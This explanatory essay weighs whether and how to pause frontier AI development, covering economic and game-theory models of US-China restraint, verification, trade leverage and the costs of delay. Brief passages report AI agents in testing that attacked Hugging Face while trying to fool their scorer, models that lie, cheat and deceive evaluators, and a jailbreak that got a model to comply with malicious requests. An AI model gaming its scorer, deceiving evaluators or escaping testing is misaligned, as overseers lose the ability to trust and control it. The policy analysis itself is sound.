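Gan, an economist, modeled how long a leader could stop before a rival caught up. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

Suppose the leader has stopped and the follower is 30 points behind on some scale of capability. The follower at first gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from diffusion. Catching up takes it about 12 months, rather than the six it would take at that initial speed, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Once the gap is down to 15 points, diffusion adds only 2 points a month, and near the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own research. In general, if the follower's own research adds *a* points a month and diffusion closes a share *δ*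 of the remaining gap each month, closing an initial gap of *G* points takes ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months.

Gan's main example also gives 12 months, for a follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. However, Gan chose the rate of diffusion to match that figure, which is a judgment by the AI Futures Project rather than a finding.

The example covers the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering side of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, a figure that also follows largely from assumed inputs. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and spends them on safety research, the chance falls to 29%. A joint 12-month pause lowers it only slightly more, to 27%, but a joint pause can safely last longer, and 24 months would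 lower it to 7%.

These results assume that the country that finishes first can end the danger from the other's AI. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes developing it, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

Some rules that make American AI safer could make the world less safe if China kept racing. Gan tested a rule much like Amodei's waiting period, under which researchers have to use older models. The rule lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 68% when the follower was ignored, but raised the global chance from 80% to 87% when the follower was racing. It slows the leader most near the end of the period, so the follower can catch up just when models are most dangerous. The chance was much lower, at 41%, under a rule that had the leader use 5% of its compute for new capabilities and 25% for safety research throughout the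 period.

### Why a pause could run out of time

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In Gan's model this is true only if a cheater faces a high enough risk of detection. Gan gives the possible outcomes these values:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
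| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, a country that cheats still gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late, but only 1.0 if the rival finds out in time and resumes its own work. Once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, cheating is no better on average than keeping the agreement.

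To respond in time, the leader must react before a cheating follower overtakes it. This response window is 12 months at the start of the pause. But Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. A secret program that starts later therefore has more compute and reaches the leader's frozen level sooner, even though neither country has openly advanced.

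If the window is shorter, monitoring has to be faster to keep the same 32% chance of detection, and that costs more. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
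| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The agreement's burden on governments equals its benefit to them when the window is 6.89 months long, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, governments could still deter cheating, but the agreement would no longer be worthwhile for them.

Monitoring that deters a breakout may also fail to prevent one. With a 32% chance of timely detection, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring from the start, far more than either country would pay for. Even when an agreement is worthwhile, racing remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

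Small changes to the example move the date a long way:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 (the end of the period the model covers) |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
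| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal in compute and capability, and only a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Shared safety research helps an agreement hold because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable, and both sides are then willing to pay for more monitoring. An agreement is harder to sustain when the follower has as much compute as the leader, because the follower no longer depends on diffusion. It catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement with such a rival could at least begin.

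Growth in compute shortens the window, so a treaty that also capped chip production, as MIRI's draft could, would slow the process. Better research methods would probably still shorten the window.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan had no evidence of how much governments value survival or control over AI, and chose an illustrative value for the cost of monitoring. The model also leaves out the risk that inspections will reveal military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

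One of Gan's checks shows how much the assumed values matter. The main example assumes that governments think a race carries a 40% chance of catastrophe. When Gan used the much higher risk from the simulated race, cooperation was worthwhile only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. The finding that time to respond shrinks while compute grows is more dependable, since it held in every variation that began with any time to respond.

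### Plan A

The best-known plan for the United States and China to pause AI development would have them stop for five years, much longer than 18.9 months. This is Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI is about as capable as top human experts, and resume in 2040.

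Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal could work even if each government expects the other to cheat. Chip factories would sell only to licensed customers, with auditors from both countries watching. Investigators would trace existing chips through sales records and electricity use, and the two governments would move them to data centers that each side could inspect. Companies could keep training models there, below a capability limit that the governments would raise together. All AI research would be public.

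The AI Futures Project expects investigators to find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The follower in Gan's model is much faster because it can run its entire normal research program in secret. Research speed in that model rises with the square root of compute, so a project with 1.5% of a country's chips would work at about 12% of the normal speed. If investigators found only 90% of the chips, the project could work at about 32% of the normal speed. A five-year pause therefore depends heavily on investigators finding nearly all the chips.

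Plan A would change Gan's results in other ways. Public research would make monitoring cheaper and let both countries share safety work, which would help the agreement last. But dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders, and rivals that are nearly equal have less time to respond to cheating.

The deal should not last too long either. Treaties tend to collapse when relations sour, as New START did. A hidden project would also keep advancing, and cheaper training would eventually make secret work too hard to find. The AI Futures Project therefore wants AI models about as capable as top human experts to work out how to control stronger ones during the pause. If they failed, the world would reach 2040 with a weakening deal and the main danger unresolved.

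Plan A deliberately assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments follow their own interests. China's consent is easier to believe than America's, because China is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States would lose the lead that Trump wants to keep.

Some critics reject the plan's premise that superintelligence would otherwise destroy humanity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the group does not oppose growth but that people have to avoid the risks to benefit from it.

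### Trade and chips as leverage

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade, to give China more reason to accept a mutual slowdown. Amodei's plan would keep American chip controls while China slowed down, so it risks leaving China permanently in second place, which Goldstein and Salib say China will refuse.

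Gan's model supports their view of China's incentives. The main example assumes the two countries would end up with equal control over advanced AI. If the leader would instead get 60% of the control, cooperation is worthwhile only until month 2.9, because the follower has less to gain from keeping the agreement. If the leader would get 45%, cooperation is worthwhile until month 25.7.

A threat instead makes refusal and cheating less attractive. Suppose a cut in trade would leave China worse off by 0.3 in Gan's units if it refused to sign or if monitors caught it cheating in time, and would not hurt the United States. Cooperation would then be worthwhile until about month 23 instead of month 18.9. But a cut in trade would actually hurt both countries, so China might doubt that the United States would go through with it.

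A new American rule shows how much pressure the United States can put on Chinese companies. Since November 19, 2026, data centers outside the United States have needed a license to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, which closes off a common way of using Nvidia chips without importing them. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, and that officials will decide case by case.

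The Chinese developer Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its next flagship model might not appear until around the middle of 2027. Another developer, Zhipu, has already missed its November date for a new model, partly because American companies have made distillation harder. The new rule could delay that model until early 2027 or later. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the companies.

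Other Chinese companies are less exposed. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely most on foreign data centers, while others combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to build systems around its chips. Triolo expects it to be clear in 2027 whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the United States will lose much of this leverage.

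Restricting chips may also weaken the leverage that the restrictions give the United States. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, a Shanghai investor calls the combined effect of the chip rule and the measures against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term. The head of a Chinese research firm says the rule could speed up the switch to Chinese chips. Once companies have rebuilt their software around those chips, an American offer to lift the restrictions would be worth less to them.

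In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, McFaul makes a similar point about trade in general. Chinese leaders have more to lose from a conflict while their economy depends on the outside world, so cutting all ties would remove a reason for restraint. He favors limits on technology that threatens American security and continued trade in most other things.

China can apply pressure too. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, says in Trivium China Podcast's *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem* that China keeps targeting supplies that matter to American national security. Fear of disrupted trade has changed American policy before. In late 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let China buy advanced AI chips and got little in return, according to The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025). Because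 the United States backed down over chips then, a new threat to restrict their sale would be less credible.

### Does pressure destroy trust?

MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes how each country's restrictions prompt more from the other. The United States decides who may use its most capable models, partly because officials fear that China would use them to attack American infrastructure. China, which has the same fear about American models, is moving toward similar controls on its own best models and has told users to remove Anthropic's. American officials are in turn considering wider bans on Chinese models, although many American companies rely on them. MacCarthy sees talks on AI safety as a way for both countries to end this cycle.

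In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander propose keeping export controls out of those talks. Experts from the two countries would share methods for testing models and reducing risks, without binding promises or concessions. Such exchanges could survive a trade dispute, but they would not give either country a reason to slow AI development.

Pressure also makes it easier for Chinese leaders to see a slowdown as a trap. China has accused the United States of trying to create a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American recalls reminding a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow slowly began to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart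 replied that this had turned out badly for the Soviet Union.

The objection is strongest when the United States doesn't say what would end the pressure. Goldstein and Salib propose using a threat to get a deal, but the November rule, which followed a scandal at Nvidia, doesn't offer to lift the restrictions if China slows down. China could reasonably conclude that the restrictions would stay whatever it did. To work as leverage, the rule would need to include a public offer, such as more licenses in return for inspections.

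### A pact without trust

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, considers an agreement with China foolish because "we don't have trust and we can't verify", the Associated Press reported. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) replies that a pact can be designed for rivals who will never trust each other. She once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and money laundering is a field in which governments cooperate without much trust.

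Wagman proposes that the United States and China agree in advance on when to slow AI development, rather than negotiate how fast it should go. They could disagree about censorship and military AI as long as both wanted to avoid losing control of AI or suffering a catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack.

The warning signs could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, cleverer attempts to manipulate tests, rapid progress toward dangerous abilities, and unusual growth in a developer's compute. When the signs showed that danger was outpacing safeguards, developers would have to slow or stop particular kinds of work. The attack on Hugging Face might well have counted as a warning sign, since the agents were trying to fool their scorer.

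The two governments already share some concerns about AI. Chinese official guidance lists AI that improves itself, deceives its evaluators or escapes from test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But the guidance is not binding, and Chinese rules do not let independent evaluators stay inside a company while it develops a model.

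Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make the risks and drawbacks of cheating large enough that countries are better off complying, which is also the condition in Gan's model. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, works in a similar way. Its members, which include the United States and China, review one another's laws and publish a list of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat those countries with more caution. Pakistan tightened its laws and left the list in 2022, after four years on it. But banks could hardly shun the United States or China, so an AI pact would need a penalty that each could impose on the other.

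Warning signs based on capability would also affect the leader first, because American companies would probably reach an agreed danger level months before Chinese ones. If only the companies that had reached it had to stop, Chinese companies could catch up, which the United States would resist. If every company had to stop at the same time, China would remain behind, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. The two countries could compromise by letting China continue up to the danger level and then holding both there. This would give China parity, but each country would have less time to respond if the other cheated.

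## What would limits cost, and could they do harm?

Limiting AI development could justify almost any sacrifice if it prevented a catastrophe, but if it only delayed a safe technology, people would die or lose income for no benefit. Governments would have to choose without knowing which was the case. An economist and a philosopher have each used formal analysis to try to work out how much risk the benefits of AI would justify.

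### How much risk is faster growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI that raises incomes by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The paper values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times what the average person consumes in a year. Each year of using the AI therefore has an expected cost of 6% of a year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should use it. If the yearly risk were 2%, the cost would be 12% and society should never switch the AI on.

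As people get richer, they would give up more years' consumption for a year of life. In the 1% case, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income is worth the same, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time incomes would be 55 times higher and the total chance of extinction would be 33%. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, society should stop after four and a half years, with incomes 57% higher and a total risk of 4%.

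In a second version, the AI carries a single risk of extinction when society first uses it. Jones calculated the largest risk worth taking, assuming that incomes would otherwise grow by 2% a year:

| Value of each doubling of income | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Unlimited income at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
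| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Economists mostly use values like those in the lower rows. At those values, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people can enjoy only so much of it. Longer lives justify far more risk, since years of life are what extinction would take away. Halving the death rate in this model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances, and it weakens if existing or specialized AI could produce many of the same cures.

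The table also leaves out waiting, because it compares using the AI only with never using it. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is much worse, and he notes that their view would lower the acceptable risk.

### When should people build superintelligence?

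Bostrom (2026) considers waiting in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he counts only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise their remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

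If the only choice were to build superintelligence now or never, and people could expect to live another 1,400 years with it and 40 without it, building it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, that chance would have to be below 33%.

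To study delay, Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year while 2.5% of people die of other causes. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than people's chance of dying in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best waiting times:

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
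|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

If waiting cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still about 19%, because another year would lower it by less than two percentage points.

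Some results depend heavily on how people value the future. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch superintelligence at once. If future years are discounted by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also assumed to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers can study a finished system. He therefore favors moving quickly until AI can do nearly all human work, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But his model puts all the danger at launch, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an AI model still in testing. If a dangerous system can escape while researchers are studying it, a late pause is much riskier than his model implies.

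The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year fits a life expectancy of 40 years, but it would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. The real rate is about 0.75%, though it will rise as today's population ages. At 0.75%, the eight-month wait in the table lengthens to about ten years.

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected more to its values than to its numbers. The calculation leaves out living people's wishes for their children to have good lives and for humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think only the interests of living people matter, but that it is useful to study one part of a complicated question at a time. He added that governments already spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. Even so, the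 same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost nobody would accept.

Another reader pointed out that ordinary medical research might also extend lives. Bostrom agrees that faster medical progress would justify a longer wait, since fewer people would die in the meantime.

### What would extra time buy?

Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, when it was first widely discussed. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking, so there was little misbehavior to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do all of these things, and he believes an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. The extra time would also let the public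 debate how people should use AI.

The value of that time depends on how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), officials cap the risk of catastrophe at about 1% a month and allow each advance in AI to arrive at most 12 months late. Without better safeguards, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research would have to halve the risk almost six times.

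If a company put all its compute into safety, each halving of the risk would take 2.9 months, and reaching the risk limit would take about 17 months, well within the 30-month deadline. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the limit and the deadline, and officials would have to accept either more risk or a longer delay.

In one plan, the company first puts all its compute into safety research and then develops AI along its usual path. Its compute quadruples each year, so after a year's delay it can keep up the usual pace of development with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work.

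Customers would get no AI services for the first two years. Gan values this loss at only 13% of five years' services, because later services would be worth much more. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, another plan would reduce the loss to 4%. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and they account for a rival only by limiting delay to 12 months.

Less optimistic assumptions can still justify some delay. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year and puts the yearly chance of some other disaster destroying civilization at about 0.1%. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) By his estimate, delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. The lower figure applies to people who care mainly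 about humanity's long-term future. He thinks researchers could easily achieve this for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

The same reasoning counts against keeping a limit until AI is provably safe, because other dangers continue in the meantime. A pause can also come too early to help. Bostrom warns that if people then conclude it was pointless, they may be less willing to pause when it matters.

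Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the whole comparison of costs and benefits. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, leaving nobody alive to enjoy the cures or the wealth. If one accepts their premise, never launching is also the best choice in Bostrom's model, which gives that result when the risk is 99% and research does nothing to reduce it.

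Scher and colleagues give several reasons to expect that attempts to control advanced AI will fail. Developers do not write a model's goals into its code, and they cannot reliably read those goals from its weights. They have not managed to stop today's models from lying or cheating on tasks. The hardest problems may appear only once AI is too capable for people to recover from a mistake.

These are good reasons to think the risk is serious, but they don't make extinction nearly certain. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance at around 10%, and argue that even this is unacceptable. Nuclear regulators guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. That argument can justify a long delay without the book's near-certainty, but if the risk is nearer 10%, supporters of a halt also have to count what people would lose.

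### Would limits give authoritarian states the lead?

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead of China's government in AI. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish the population, and powerful AI could do much of that work. A lead could also bring a military advantage, since a government might start using a new ability within weeks, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software.

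Limits could also make AI less safe. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, thinks tighter controls on chips and copying could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

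This objection is strongest against a long halt by democracies alone, because Chinese companies are only months behind. Export controls could extend the democracies' lead enough to allow a short pause, but they also make China less willing to agree to a joint slowdown.

The objection is much weaker against a limit that binds both countries. In an example from Carlsmith, the chance of human extinction is 50% if one country rushes ahead alone and 10% if neither does. Suppose a country values a world it leads at 100, a world with shared leadership at 60 and extinction at 0. Rushing alone is then worth 50 on average and mutual restraint is worth 54, so the country should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. If it valued shared leadership at 55 or less, it would rush.

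Much therefore depends on how bad American leaders think it would be to share power with China. Leaders who doubt that AI could escape human control would also have little reason to hold back. Even leaders who prefer restraint need to know that the other side is complying, which is hard to verify. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up America's lead.

### Would enforcement require too much surveillance?

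A ban works only if it is enforced, and governments may keep the powers they acquire to enforce it. Bostrom warns that an apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world toward totalitarian rule. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Under a national ban, developers abroad can continue their work and might show that the ban has become unnecessary, but under a tightly enforced global ban, nobody could do so.

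Under looser enforcement, AI development could move to secret projects or to the least cooperative countries. If governments exempted national security, it could also move from companies to militaries, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons.

At first, the monitoring would affect few people. The chip limits in MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict someone with a home computer. Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant controls on the chips themselves, so that fewer inspections would be needed.

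The draft's limits on research are a greater threat to freedom, and governments would have to rely on them more as training got cheaper. A longer halt would therefore need more surveillance. A waiting period for a few large companies would need far less surveillance, since evaluators could work only inside those companies.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is riskier because, without limits, governments could use more powerful AI for mass surveillance and propaganda. That is a fair point, though a treaty that lets people keep using existing models would not prevent those abuses. An expiry date and courts that can overrule inspectors would reduce the danger of the treaty's powers becoming permanent. But if the limit expired while AI was still dangerous, the new chips and methods accumulated in the meantime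 could allow a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

### Would a halt hurt poorer countries and the economy?

Poorer people have more to gain from growth, so they may reasonably accept more risk for it. Suppose each doubling of income is worth half as much as the last, and AI brings 10% growth with a 2% yearly risk of extinction. In Jones's model, the average American should refuse the AI, but someone who consumes half as much should accept it for about five years, at a total risk of roughly 10%. For that person, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years' consumption, so the yearly risk is equivalent to losing 5% of a year's consumption, and the growth is worth more than that.

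The same formula cannot guide decisions about the world's poorest people, because it wrongly treats life as worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. The general point about need still holds. Bostrom adds that people who are old or ill have the least time to wait, and that life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries.

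People who are sick or poor would lose a lot from a halt if frontier AI would otherwise have cured their diseases or raised their incomes soon. But new models would not automatically do either. Patients also need clinics and affordable drugs, and new medicines take years to test. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing AI, and researchers could keep developing medical applications. Poorer countries would also suffer in an AI catastrophe, though they have little say in whether to risk one. An agreement that shared AI tools with them would answer this objection much better than one that only stopped development.

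The economic cost in rich countries could come quickly. The American stock market depends heavily on AI, so a sudden halt would probably lower share prices and stop many orders for chips and data centers. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would hurt industry and financial markets. Bostrom fears that a recession could increase conflict by making people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

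Jones uses a common estimate that an American life is worth about $10 million. By that estimate, if a halt caused a recession that cost the average American $4,000, a tenth of a year's consumption, the loss would be worth accepting to avoid a 0.04% chance of death. Even a deep recession is therefore a weak argument against a limit that lowers the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, though it would be a strong argument if the limit achieved nothing.

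Averages don't show who loses a job or a pension, though, and voters might abandon the limit before it did any good. Slowing down gradually would reduce this danger, because companies could keep selling models and building new ones.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, above all how fast extra time would reduce the danger. By Carlsmith's figures, delay is worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk by two percentage points a year, but not if it lowers the risk by only 0.05 points a year. This holds whether one cares about living people or future generations.

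In the cases in between, the right choice depends on what people value. If research during a delay cut the risk from AI by half a percentage point a year, someone who counts only living people should want AI soon, because more of them would die waiting than the research would save. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should want to wait, because other disasters threaten it less than AI does.

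Caring about the future can justify taking more risk. In one version of Jones's model, AI brings unlimited income and halves the death rate, and each doubling of income is worth half as much as the last. Giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. This result again assumes that society must use the AI now or never. If people could build it safely a few years later, future generations would lose almost nothing by waiting, but some people alive today would lose their only chance of a longer life.

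The two sides also disagree about whether to trust governments or companies. Supporters of a halt have to believe that governments would use their new powers fairly and give them up once the danger had passed, while opponents have to believe that companies would stop in time voluntarily, even though each would lose ground to its rivals by stopping.
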